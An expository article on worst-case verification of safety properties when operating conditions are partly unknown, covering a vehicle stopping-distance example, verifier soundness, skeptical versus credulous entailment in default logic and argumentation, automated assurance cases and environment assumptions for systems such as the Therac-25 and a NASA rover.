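# Worst-case verification of safety properties when operating conditions are partly unknown

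## What "safe under every admissible condition" means

Worst-case verification is a way to check that a system is safe when its builders do not know exactly what conditions it will meet. Engineers write down the range of conditions that could occur and try to prove that the system stays safe in all of them, including the worst. Testing, by contrast, examines only some of the conditions, and reliability analysis estimates how often a system will fail. Control engineers, chip designers and programmers have long used worst-case verification, and researchers now apply it to neural networks.

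The question only makes sense once someone has fixed the system, the requirement and the conditions. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, places the system in an environment, "the world". Engineers record the relevant facts about the world as assumptions, and the effects they want the system to have on the world as requirements. Assumptions usually leave a good deal open. "The friction of the road is at least 0.3" is true of dry asphalt and of many wet roads. The admissible conditions are all the possibilities that the assumptions do not rule out. Call the set of them C. A single member c of that set describes one case in full, with every uncertain assumption settled one way or the other; logicians call such a case a completion. If P is the requirement, the claim to verify is:

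*for every condition c in the set C, the system in c satisfies P.*

Even a flawless proof of safety over C gives little reason to trust the real system if C doesn't match reality. Rushby splits the case for trusting a system into four claims: the requirements match what the customer wants, the assumptions correctly describe the world, the specification meets the requirements given the assumptions, and the implementation meets the specification given the assumptions. Mathematical proof can address the last two claims, because they relate one document to another. Only measurement and judgement can show that the assumptions, including the choice of C, are right.

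### Safety properties

P has to be a safety property in the technical sense, which is narrower than the everyday one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy P. "The vehicle never hits the obstacle" is a safety property, since a recording that stops at the moment of impact is enough to establish the violation. "The vehicle eventually arrives" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, because at any moment the vehicle may still arrive. A proof of safety is no evidence that a system is useful, since a car that never leaves the garage will never drive into an obstacle.

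Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, express the safety of a program as the statement that running it on any input for any number of steps produces no violation. One input that leads to a violation refutes this statement, but no number of passed tests establishes it unless the tests are known to cover every case. A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking them one at a time. It usually uses an invariant, a property of the system's states that holds at the start, continues to hold after each step and is incompatible with a violation. By induction, no run of any length then reaches a violation.

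### Four kinds of unknown

An input is whatever the system receives and must respond to, such as a camera image or a typed command. A fixed parameter is an unknown number that stays the same throughout a run, such as the mass of a crane's load. A disturbance, such as gusts of wind, changes during the run, so one condition in C is an entire history of gusts. The structure of the environment is the set of objects and connections that exist in it. For example, a second vehicle may be hidden behind a parked van, or a computer may have a network connection that its operators forgot.

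The difference between a fixed parameter and a disturbance affects how strong a guarantee can be. Researchers have studied this difference in robust Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step decisions where the probability of reaching each next state is known only to lie in some set. An imaginary opponent picks the probabilities from that set. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) restates two versions of the model that Iyengar defined in 2005. In the static version, the opponent must pick the same probabilities each time the system takes the same action in the same state. In the dynamic version, it may pick new ones each time. A dynamic opponent can do everything a static one can, so the result guaranteed against it is never better and may be worse. Treating a fixed unknown as a changing one is therefore conservative. A crane proved safe for a load whose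 weight may change at every instant is also safe for a load of fixed weight, but the proof may fail for a safe crane because it must cover weight changes that no real load undergoes. The opposite simplification is risky, because a crane proved safe in a constant wind may still be unsafe in gusts.

Structure is harder to capture because it cannot be expressed as a number in an interval. One approach is to list the alternatives. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses a finite list of environments with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, so an event that is possible in one environment may be impossible in another. The goal is a single strategy with guarantees in every listed environment, even though the actual one is unknown. The guarantees do not cover environments missing from the list.

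### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle travels at v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears ahead. With reaction delay t, friction coefficient μ (mu) and gravitational acceleration g = 9.81 m/s², it stops after

*d = v·t + v²/(2·μ·g).*

The term v·t is the distance covered before the brakes act. The other term is the braking distance, which Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola (2022), in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, derive by setting the vehicle's kinetic energy equal to the work done by friction. Let the assumptions be that friction lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and the delay between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. Both are fixed parameters for the length of one stop. The set C is then a rectangle, with friction along one side and delay along the other, and P is the requirement that the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle. The four corners of the rectangle give these distances:

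| Friction | Delay | Reaction part | Braking part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 14.3 m | 15.8 m |
| 0.8 | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 14.3 m | 21.8 m |
| 0.3 | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 38.2 m | 39.7 m |
| 0.3 | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 38.2 m | 45.7 m |

With 50 m of clear road, the vehicle is safe in every admissible condition. With 10 m it is safe in none, because stopping takes 15.8 m even in the best case. With 30 m, safety depends on the condition. If friction is above about 0.51, the vehicle stops in time whatever the delay, and if friction is below about 0.40, it hits the obstacle whatever the delay. Between those values, the outcome depends on the delay.

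Four calculations are enough to verify infinitely many conditions here because a longer delay always lengthens the stopping distance and higher friction always shortens it. From any point in the rectangle, raising the delay to 0.5 and lowering the friction to 0.3 cannot shorten the distance, so no point is worse than that corner. Without this argument, the four calculations would show only that the system is safe under the four conditions tested. In many other systems, the worst case may lie between the extremes. A suspension may be steady at the lowest and highest speeds but shake violently at a speed in between, where it resonates, and a check of the extremes alone would miss this.

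On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, braking alone takes 114.7 m, and the total is over 116 m even with the shortest delay. The proof for 50 m is still correct, but it does not apply here because a coefficient of 0.1 lies outside C. The vehicle would also exceed 50 m on less slippery ice. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola put dry asphalt at about 0.80 and report that hard ice can reduce friction to about 0.20 even with studded tyres. At 0.20, this vehicle needs between 59 and 65 m to stop. Whether engineers should widen C to include ice, or have the vehicle detect ice and slow down, is a separate question from whether the proof is correct.

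### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier, the program or procedure that does the checking, can prove that the property holds for every condition in C. It can also refute the property with a counterexample, which is one admissible condition together with a run in which the property fails. For 30 m of clear road, friction 0.3 and delay 0.5 give a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by redoing the calculation. The verifier may also stop without an answer because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

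A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when an admissible counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses a slightly different definition, calling a method complete if it confirms every true property. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one wastes effort on safe systems.

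Many sound verifiers work by over-approximation. They replace the exact behaviour of the system, which may be too complicated to compute, with a simpler set that contains all of it and possibly more. Suppose a crude verifier rounds the reaction distance up to 8 m and the braking distance up to 40 m. Its bound of 48 m proves the vehicle safe with 50 m of clear road. With 47 m, the vehicle is still safe because the true worst case is 45.7 m, but the bound is too loose to prove it. No counterexample exists either, so the verdict is "undecided" until someone computes a tighter bound. A common remedy, called branch and bound, divides the problem into smaller parts on which an easily computed bound is tight enough.

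A sound verifier can reject many correct programs. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, a tool for proving programs correct, by comparing its verdicts on a large number of generated programs with what the programs did when run. Boogie accepted no incorrect programs, but it rejected 65,347 correct ones, about 20% of all the correct programs in the experiment. Some false alarms were unavoidable because Boogie's designers chose soundness and no algorithm can decide the correctness of every program.

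*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools in this yearly contest earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an undecided case, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the organisers asked for a valid counterexample, which is easy to check, from the tool that reported a violation. Proofs are harder for outsiders to check. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes how software verifiers can publish a "witness" with each verdict, either the failing run or the invariants behind the proof, so that users need not trust the verifier.

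### The order of the quantifiers

Requiring one design that is safe in every condition is much stronger than requiring that each condition have some safe design. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, illustrate the difference with a card game. A deck holds two copies of one card type and one copy of another, and the player must name the duplicated type. Each of the two possible decks has a correct guess, but no single guess is correct for both.

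The player can do better by drawing cards before guessing. With enough draws, the chance of a misleading sample becomes as small as desired, but never zero. One strategy can therefore win against either deck with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no strategy wins with certainty. Learning during operation reduces the difference between the two demands but does not eliminate it.

The same problem arises if the designer chooses the vehicle's speed. With 30 m of clear road, if friction and delay were known exactly, the vehicle could safely drive at up to 20.9 m/s in the best admissible condition but only 11.9 m/s in the worst. A single speed that is safe in every admissible condition therefore cannot exceed 11.9 m/s. A friction sensor would let the speed vary with the road, but its errors would add another unknown to C.

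A worst-case guarantee must also specify whether the imaginary opponent sees the decision maker's action before choosing the unknown conditions. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a decision between two actions whose outcomes depend on a single unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9. A high value is bad for one action and a low value is bad for the other. The decision maker can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if the opponent sets the number after seeing the action, but 75 if the opponent must set it without seeing the action.

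Sometimes the designer can choose the unknown values. Suilen and colleagues contrast robust decision processes with parameter synthesis, which is used to determine whether some setting of the parameters makes the requirement hold for every policy. Finding one such setting is appropriate when an engineer can choose the values, but when operating conditions determine them, the requirement should hold for every admissible value.

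### Worst case and average case

Computing an average requires a probability for each condition, which C alone does not include. If every combination of friction and delay in the rectangle is equally likely, the mean stopping distance is 27.0 m. With 30 m of clear road, the vehicle would still hit the obstacle in about 30% of cases, even though the mean is below 30 m.

Bordais and Raskin relate the two standards for a finite list of environments. A strategy's worst-case value is its probability of success in the least favourable environment, and its average value weights its probability of success in each environment by a prior probability. They first show that, if the prior gives every environment some weight, a strategy succeeds with probability 1 on average exactly when it does so in the worst environment, because a lower probability in any environment would bring the average below 1.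 They also show that the best achievable worst-case value equals the lowest of the best achievable average values over all possible priors. Someone who trusts no particular prior and wants a figure that holds under all of them therefore ends up with the worst-case value.

The average is a reasonable standard when a situation recurs many times, there are data on how often each condition occurs, and good outcomes can make up for bad ones, as with fuel consumption. The worst case is a better standard when one failure is intolerable or when nobody has good grounds for the probabilities. It is also the natural standard against an attacker, who will look for the rare conditions in which the system fails, so their rarity offers little protection.

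Commercial aviation combines probabilistic and worst-case requirements. According to Rushby, US rules require catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at around one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also set a worst-case requirement for single failures, none of which may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but notes that they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about input distributions that may not hold in practice. Worst-case guarantees also need assumptions about the environment, and they are harder to obtain for large systems.

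Worst-case guarantees also reduce performance. With 30 m of clear road, a designer who required only a mean stopping distance of 30 m could allow a speed of 15.9 m/s. The worst-case limit of 11.9 m/s is a quarter lower, and without a friction sensor it applies on dry roads as well as wet ones. Widening C lowers the limit further. With 50 m clear, admitting friction down to 0.1 would cut the permitted speed from 15.7 to 9.4 m/s, however seldom the road is icy, because the most extreme admissible condition sets the limit for all the others. Participants in the workshop were concerned that over-approximating the worst case could make systems overly cautious and, as a result, less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow could be hit from behind.

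## Skeptical and credulous entailment

In the stopping-distance example, the assumptions were ranges of numbers. Many safety arguments rest instead on rules with exceptions, such as "a sensor works unless there is evidence of a fault", and two such rules can support opposite conclusions. Logicians have two standards for what follows from such assumptions. A conclusion follows *skeptically* if it holds in every acceptable way of settling the assumptions, as a worst-case guarantee must, and *credulously* if it holds in at least one.

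### Default logic

In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979; journal version 1980), Reiter proposed a logic for reasoning with incomplete information. A default rule has a premise, a justification and a conclusion. Someone who has derived the premise may draw the conclusion if the justification is consistent with everything else they believe. In the rule "birds usually fly", the premise is "Tweety is a bird", and "Tweety flies" is both the justification and the conclusion. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude that it flies. They must withdraw that conclusion if they learn that Tweety cannot fly, whereas in classical logic new premises never remove an earlier conclusion.

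A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of default rules. Which rules apply depends on the final set of beliefs, but that set also depends on which rules apply. The definition of acceptable belief therefore starts with a candidate set E and checks it, as Thomas and Vollmer (2010) describe in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*. The check builds a set of beliefs starting from W. Each step adds the logical consequences of the beliefs reached so far, along with the conclusion of every rule whose premise is among those beliefs and whose justification does not contradict E. If this process generates exactly E, then E is an *extension* of the theory.

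A theory can have several extensions because one rule can block another. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, writes it with two facts, that Nixon is a Quaker and that he is a Republican, and two default rules, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Applying the Quaker rule first gives an extension that contains "Nixon is a pacifist", which blocks the Republican rule. Applying the Republican rule first gives an extension that contains "Nixon is not a pacifist", which blocks the Quaker rule. According to Thomas and Vollmer, a theory with n default rules may have any number of extensions from 0 to 2ⁿ.

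Each statement about Nixon follows credulously but not skeptically. As Horty points out, someone who believed every credulous conclusion would believe both statements but not their conjunction, since no extension contains both. Credulous entailment is thus a poor guide to what to believe, but it is useful for finding hazards. If "the brakes fail" follows credulously, at least one coherent reading of the assumptions leads to brake failure.

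A conclusion does not follow skeptically if any extension lacks it, even if no extension contains its negation. Suppose an inspection report says that a vehicle's brakes passed, but the report may be about a different vehicle. One default rule lets engineers assume that the report is about this vehicle, and another lets them assume that it is not. The first rule leads to an extension containing "this vehicle's brakes passed". The second leads to an extension containing neither this statement nor its negation, because a report on another vehicle is no evidence either way. The statement therefore does not follow skeptically, even though its negation does not follow credulously, so engineers cannot conclude that a vehicle is safe just because they failed to derive a hazard.

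Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter formalized statements about the reasoner's own knowledge, and did not directly formalize informal defaults such as "birds usually fly". In a safety argument, "sensors usually work" is a claim about sensors that failure data could support or undermine. The rule "if nothing we know suggests a fault, the sensor works" depends instead on what we know, so it applies whenever the fault log is empty, even if that is because nobody has inspected the sensor.

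### How hard the two questions are

One extension that contains a conclusion is enough to establish credulous entailment, and one that lacks it is enough to refute skeptical entailment. Finding such an extension is hard because there may be as many as 2ⁿ combinations of rules to search. Many hard search problems belong to the class NP, in which a proposed solution is easy to check. In default logic, even checking a candidate extension is hard, because it requires working out what follows logically from the beliefs it contains.

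Gottlob and Stillman independently proved in 1992 that credulous reasoning is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ and skeptical reasoning is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, a result that Thomas and Vollmer restate. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer could check quickly using a subroutine that solved NP problems instantly, and in Π₂ᵖ if every "no" answer has such a proof. Computer scientists generally believe that both classes contain problems harder than any in NP.

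Restricting formulas to "and" and "or" makes skeptical and credulous entailment coincide, because the theory then has exactly one extension. But without negation, the language cannot express the rule that Republicans are not pacifists, and conflicts of that kind are the reason for distinguishing the two types of entailment.

### When the argument itself is uncertain

Default logic takes the facts and rules as given, but safety reviewers may not know whether an objection applies. Argumentation frameworks can represent this uncertainty. An ordinary framework, as Dung introduced it in 1995, is a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Here, an extension is a set of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together, and a "semantics" is a rule for deciding which sets qualify. Grounded semantics always selects exactly one set. The set starts with every argument that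 nothing attacks. It then gains every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set, and this step repeats until nothing changes.

Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2018), study frameworks in which some arguments or attacks may or may not exist. Deciding for each uncertain element whether it exists produces a completion, which is an ordinary framework. An argument is *possibly* accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and *necessarily* accepted if it is accepted in all of them. A single completion may have several extensions, so there are four questions to ask about an argument:

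| | Credulous | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Does some extension of some completion contain it? | Is there a completion whose extensions all contain it? |
| Necessary | Does every completion have an extension that contains it? | Does every extension of every completion contain it? |

Consider a safety review with three arguments: "safe to operate", "the brakes may overheat" and "the monitor works". The overheating argument attacks the safety claim. The monitor argument may attack the overheating argument, but the reviewers do not know whether the monitor measures brake temperature. There are two completions:

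- If the monitor argument does attack the overheating argument, grounded semantics first accepts "the monitor works", which nothing attacks. That argument defeats the only objection to "safe to operate", so the safety claim is accepted next.
- If it does not, nothing attacks "the brakes may overheat". Grounded semantics accepts it along with "the monitor works", and the safety claim fails.

The safety claim is therefore possibly but not necessarily accepted. Each completion has only one extension, so the credulous and skeptical questions have the same answers here.

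Skeptical and credulous entailment can differ under preferred semantics. A preferred extension is a maximal set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together counter every outside attack on any of them. Suppose the reviewers confirm that the monitor measures brake temperature, but a technician reports that the monitor is broken. The monitor has passed its self-test, so "the monitor works" attacks "the monitor is broken". The reverse attack is uncertain because the technician may have examined a different vehicle. Without the reverse attack, the only preferred extension contains the safety claim, but with it there is also a second extension, which contains "the monitor is broken" and "the brakes may overheat". The answer to the first three questions in the table is therefore yes, and only necessary skeptical acceptance fails.

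Knowing whether a claim is possibly or necessarily accepted also helps reviewers decide what to investigate. Baumeister and colleagues note that, given a preliminary answer, reviewers may not need to resolve the uncertainty. If a claim is necessarily accepted, or not even possibly accepted, nothing they could learn about the uncertain elements would change the verdict. In the first example, reviewers could settle the matter by checking the monitor's specification. If the designers could still add a temperature sensor, the right question would be whether the claim is possibly accepted, because the designers would control the uncertain element.

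Each uncertain element can double the number of completions, so 20 of them can produce about a million. Under grounded semantics, this makes an easy problem hard. Possible acceptance becomes NP-complete, and necessary acceptance becomes coNP-complete. Under preferred semantics, necessary skeptical acceptance stays in Π₂ᵖ, the same class as skeptical acceptance without uncertainty, because "for every completion" and "for every extension" combine into a single search for a counterexample. Possible skeptical acceptance combines "there is a completion" with "for every extension", which puts it in a harder class, Σ₃ᵖ.

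Mailly's *Extension-based Semantics for Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* defines extensions directly on the incomplete framework, in a weak and a strong version, so completions need not be listed. Under these definitions, uncertainty adds no complexity for nearly all the problems studied, and in experiments standard logic solvers handled them efficiently. But the definitions use different notions of acceptance, so a positive answer does not by itself establish that a claim holds in every completion.

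### The lottery paradox

Skeptical reasoning can still reach an unsafe conclusion if the extensions it relies on are wrong. Poole's *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* (1989) gives an example of a default theory whose only extension is wrong. By default, each of a person's arms is usable unless it is broken. Matt is known to have a broken arm, but nobody remembers which. In one common way of writing such rules, each rule applies as long as its own arm might be unbroken, so both apply, and it follows that both arms are usable. If the arms were two brake circuits, skeptical reasoning would approve both, even though one is known to be faulty.

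The error disappears if the theory also states that a broken arm is not usable. The two rules then conflict, and each of the two resulting extensions has one usable arm. But making every assumption explicit in this way leads to another problem, the lottery paradox. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 1997) describes a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. It seems reasonable to assume that any given ticket will lose, but this assumption cannot be true of every ticket. Default logic therefore produces a million extensions, each with a different winner. No ticket loses in all of them, so skeptical reasoning does not support the conclusion that any given ticket will lose, although each has only a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

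In Poole's example, a database records that Tweety is a bird but not which species. Nearly every species is exceptional in some way. Emus do not fly, hummingbirds are unusually small, and sandpipers nest on the ground. Assuming that Tweety is typical in every respect therefore rules out every species except the canary. If someone then records that canaries are unusually bright, no species is typical in every respect. The system can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, because in one extension Tweety is typical in everything except flight.

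Poole proves that no system can have all four of the following properties:

- If "birds fly" is a default and Tweety is known only to be a bird, the system concludes that Tweety flies.
- If it concludes two things separately, it also concludes that both are true.
- It can represent "either this or that" facts alongside any defaults that do not directly conflict.
- It never concludes something known to be false.

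The proof uses a set of defaults that each assign a different property to birds, and the fact that no bird has all of these properties. The first requirement implies that Tweety has each property, and the second implies that Tweety has all of them, which contradicts that fact. Systems that require a conclusion to be in every extension drop the first requirement, while systems that accept a conclusion from any one extension drop the second.

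For safety purposes, losing the first property is often correct. If engineers know that exactly one of 1,000 sensors is faulty but not which, they should not rely on any particular sensor. They can still prove that a design is safe if it tolerates the failure of any single sensor.

The situation is more dangerous when they know only that *at least* one sensor is faulty. Each extension applies the default "this sensor works" as often as consistency allows, so it contains exactly one faulty sensor. "No more than one sensor is faulty" therefore holds in every extension and follows skeptically, although nobody has ruled out two faults. Checking every extension is weaker than checking every admissible condition, because the default rules have already removed the less normal conditions. A worst-case verifier would keep the double fault in the set C until someone gave a reason to exclude it.

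Poole also considers treating defaults as conventions of communication. On this view, anyone who mentions a bird that does not fly must say so, and conflicting extensions are a sign that someone has left out an exception and that the database should be corrected. This suits a design team whose members can ask one another questions, but it does not help when nobody knows the missing fact.

### Floating conclusions

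A floating conclusion is one that every extension contains, but for incompatible reasons. Horty argues that a skeptical reasoner may reasonably reject such a conclusion, and gives the example of a man whose parents are both dying, each with half a million dollars. He wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least one of the two sums. His brother writes that the man will inherit their mother's money and the brother will inherit their father's. His sister writes that the man will inherit their father's money and the sister will inherit their mother's. Both siblings have always been reliable, but they cannot both be right.

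The example has two extensions, one for each letter, and the man inherits half a million dollars in both. He should therefore pay the deposit, according to standard skeptical reasoning. Horty thinks the man could reasonably refuse. At least one sibling must be wrong, so both might be, and he might inherit nothing. The inference is valid only if at least one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no general reason for a skeptic to assume this. A stricter form of skepticism would accept a conclusion only if the same argument supported it in every extension.

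Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002), replies that the fault lies in how Horty represents the examples. If two witnesses contradict each other, that is a reason to doubt both, and the theory should include a rule to that effect. With that rule, neither witness's statement follows, so there is no floating conclusion to reject. Other floating conclusions seem sound to Prakken. Brygt Rykkje, for example, has a Norwegian name but was born in the Netherlands. Whether he is Norwegian or Dutch, he probably likes ice skating, and the conflict between his name and his birthplace does not make either clue less reliable.

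Prakken also finds a risk in discarding disputed arguments too early, as an earlier system of Horty's did. In one example, Dixon is a Quaker, so he is probably a pacifist and therefore probably has no gun. But he is also a Republican, so he is probably not a pacifist, and he lives in Chicago, which is a weaker reason to think he has a gun. If the dispute over pacifism removes the first argument, the weak argument from Chicago is left unopposed, and the system concludes that Dixon has a gun. In a safety review, the equivalent mistake would be to delete a disputed warning and then treat the claim it opposed as established. Grounded semantics avoids this because a disputed argument can still prevent others from being accepted. It also does not produce floating conclusions.

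Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compare ten examples and propose accepting floating conclusions by default, with two exceptions. The first applies when the conflicting claims allow a compromise under which the conclusion would not hold. Horty had contrasted two women who each work in one city and have a spouse in another. Mary probably lives in either Vancouver, where she works, or Toronto, where her spouse is, because the cities are too far apart for her to live in between. Carol's two cities are College Park and Alexandria, and she might well live between them in Washington. The second exception applies when the conflict discredits the sources themselves, as in the yacht story. The proposal rests on the authors' judgements and those of people they asked informally, mostly academics, and they acknowledge that context and stakes affect the answer.

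Both exceptions involve a possibility that the extensions left out. Suppose one diagnostic program traces a brake warning to the pump and another traces it to a valve, and either diagnosis would mean that the brake lines are intact. An engineer can rely on the brake lines only after ruling out that both programs are wrong. Completions cover every possibility for their listed elements, since each uncertain argument or attack either exists or does not, but they can still omit an objection that nobody listed.

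### Vacuous truth

A claim about all cases is vacuously true if there are no cases. If one engineer assumes that friction is at least 0.3 and another assumes that it is at most 0.2, the set C is empty, and any vehicle is "safe in every admissible condition".

Default theories can have the same defect. Consider the rule "if it is consistent to assume that the valve is open, conclude that it is not open". Applying the rule contradicts its justification, but if the rule is not applied, nothing supports the belief that the valve is not open, which is needed to block it. A theory containing only this rule has no extension, so every statement, including both "the system is safe" and "the system is not safe", is vacuously in all of its extensions.

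Under stable semantics for argumentation frameworks, an extension is a set of arguments that attacks every argument outside it and contains no internal attacks. A framework has no stable extension if one of its arguments attacks itself and no other argument attacks it. Baumeister and colleagues explain that, under the usual definition, every argument in such a framework is skeptically accepted even though none is credulously accepted. Under an alternative definition, the answer is "no" whenever there is no stable extension, but skeptical acceptance is then somewhat harder to decide.

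A simple safeguard against vacuous acceptance is to require credulous as well as skeptical acceptance. In an incomplete framework, both must hold in every completion, because a claim can hold properly in most completions and vacuously in the rest. The added check can be harder than the original one, since under stable semantics necessary credulous acceptance belongs to a harder complexity class than necessary skeptical acceptance.

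### Automated checking of assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a requirement such as safety. It is written mostly in ordinary language, and reviewers usually check by hand whether its parts fit together. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) translates assurance cases into answer set programming, in which an engineer writes logical rules and a solver looks for sets of statements that the rules support, called stable models. Stable models play much the same role as extensions.

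The method first breaks each statement, such as "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", into an object, a property and an environment. ArduCopter, the researchers' example, is open-source software for drones. A plugin then turns evidence into facts, arguments into rules and the top-level claim into a query. Recorded doubts, known as defeaters, become conditions that count against a claim. A solver called s(CASP) tries to derive the top-level claim and, if it succeeds, shows the reasoning. If it fails, running the negated query shows why, including any defeaters that remain unresolved.

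Engineers can add rules to catch other weaknesses. A consistency rule can forbid a case from containing both the claim that a system has no vulnerabilities and the claim that it has residual security risks. A completeness rule for ArduCopter required every assessment to be finished, and the solver traced a failure to the security assessment, which was not marked complete in the case. Murugesan and colleagues also applied the method to avionics and nuclear systems, and reported positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases. The feedback is evidence that the tool is useful to them, but it does not measure how many unsafe systems the tool would catch.

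If the rules allow several stable models, one successful query establishes the claim only credulously, meaning that it holds in at least one model. A skeptical check, which requires the claim to hold in every model, would also need the negated query to fail. The solver also uses "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false when the solver cannot derive it, so it ignores any doubt that is neither recorded nor implied by a rule. Translation mistakes are another risk, particularly since the researchers have begun using language models to extract the objects, properties and environments from the text, with limited success so far.

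The researchers are also exploring *abducibles*, assumptions that the solver may make or leave out. These are a natural way to encode the uncertain attack in the brake example. The query "safe to operate" would succeed in a model where the monitor measures brake temperature, and the negated query would succeed in a model where it does not. Reviewers would see from the second model which assumption they had yet to confirm.

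## How far the environment may change before a property fails

Engineers usually know how they expect a system's environment to behave, but not how far its actual behavior may differ. They can invert worst-case verification by fixing the system and the safety property, then computing which environments keep the property true. The methods come from model checking, in which a program searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation.

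### Checking a system in its expected environment

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose design flaw caused radiation overdoses, several of them fatal. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) model both the machine and the nurse who operates it as labelled transition systems. Such a system has states, including a starting state, and transitions between them, each labelled with an action. In the environment model E, the nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The machine model M combines a terminal, a beam emitter and a turntable that holds a flattener and a spreader.

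In the composition of the two models, written E ∥ M, the models take shared actions simultaneously and other actions independently. The safety property P requires the flattener to be in place whenever the X-ray beam fires, because the beam is highly concentrated. Standard model checking proves that E ∥ M satisfies P, but the proof covers only a nurse who never goes back to correct an entry.

### Leaving some behaviour open

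One way to cover more nurses is to leave part of the model undecided. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) defines a modal transition system as one in which some transitions are required and others are merely allowed. Refining the model means deleting allowed transitions or making them required. The result is a completion when every remaining transition is required.

Suppose the nurse's ordinary keystrokes are required, while going back to correct electrons to X-rays is only allowed. A check of P can then return true, false or unknown. Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* explains how to find the answer with two ordinary checks. For a safety property, the pessimistic check includes every allowed transition, and if P holds there, the answer is true. The optimistic check includes only the required transitions, and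 if P fails there, the answer is false. Otherwise the answer is unknown, as it is for the Therac-25, because P holds without the correction and fails with it.

An answer of true or false applies to every completion, but "unknown" can be misleading. If only transitions are undecided, "unknown" means that some completions satisfy the safety property and others violate it, because the models used in the two checks are themselves completions. If engineers also leave facts undecided, such as whether a door is closed, the procedure evaluates "the door is closed or it is not closed" as unknown, although the statement is true either way.

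In *Generalized Model Checking*, Bruns and Godefroid proposed a "thorough" version that returns unknown only if one completion satisfies the property and another violates it. For linear temporal logic, a common language for describing runs, thorough checking can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The time grows more slowly with the size of the model, and only linearly for safety properties.

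Modal models can also help engineers judge whether a controller is worth looking for. *Controllability in partial and uncertain environments* examines whether all, some or none of the environments that such a model describes admit a suitable controller. Even if all of them do, there may be no single controller that works in every environment.

### The weakest assumption

With a modal model, engineers must still list the transitions they are unsure about. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer removed that requirement in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002). Their algorithm takes a software component and a safety property and returns one of three results: the property holds in every environment, it fails in every environment, or it holds in exactly the environments that meet an assumption the algorithm generates. This assumption is the weakest possible because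 it excludes no environment in which the property holds.

Their example is a component that shares a variable with its environment. Only one of them can hold a lock at any time, and P forbids them to use the variable simultaneously. The component always takes the lock before using the variable. A check against every conceivable environment fails, because an environment could ignore the lock. The algorithm works out what the environment has to do instead:

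1. It composes the component with the property, marks every violation as an error state and hides the component's internal actions, which the environment cannot control.
2. It works backwards from the errors. If the component can reach an error through internal actions alone, no environment can prevent it, so the state where those actions begin also becomes an error. If the starting state becomes an error, the property fails in every environment.
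3. It makes the model deterministic, so that each sequence of environment actions leads to one state. A sequence that may or may not end in an error counts as an error. The algorithm adds an unrestricted state for environment behaviour that the component never permits, and then deletes the error state. What remains is the assumption.

In this case, the assumption is that the environment uses the variable only while it holds the lock. Giannakopoulou and colleagues proved that an environment meets the generated assumption if and only if the component is safe in that environment.

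The method was tried on software that carries out plans for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. A developer suspected that the code violated a property but could not produce a run that violated it. From a model with 524 states, the algorithm generated an assumption with seven. The assumption required another part of the software to take a lock before reading a variable and keep it until it had cleared the variable. The design met this assumption, which made the developers more confident in the design.

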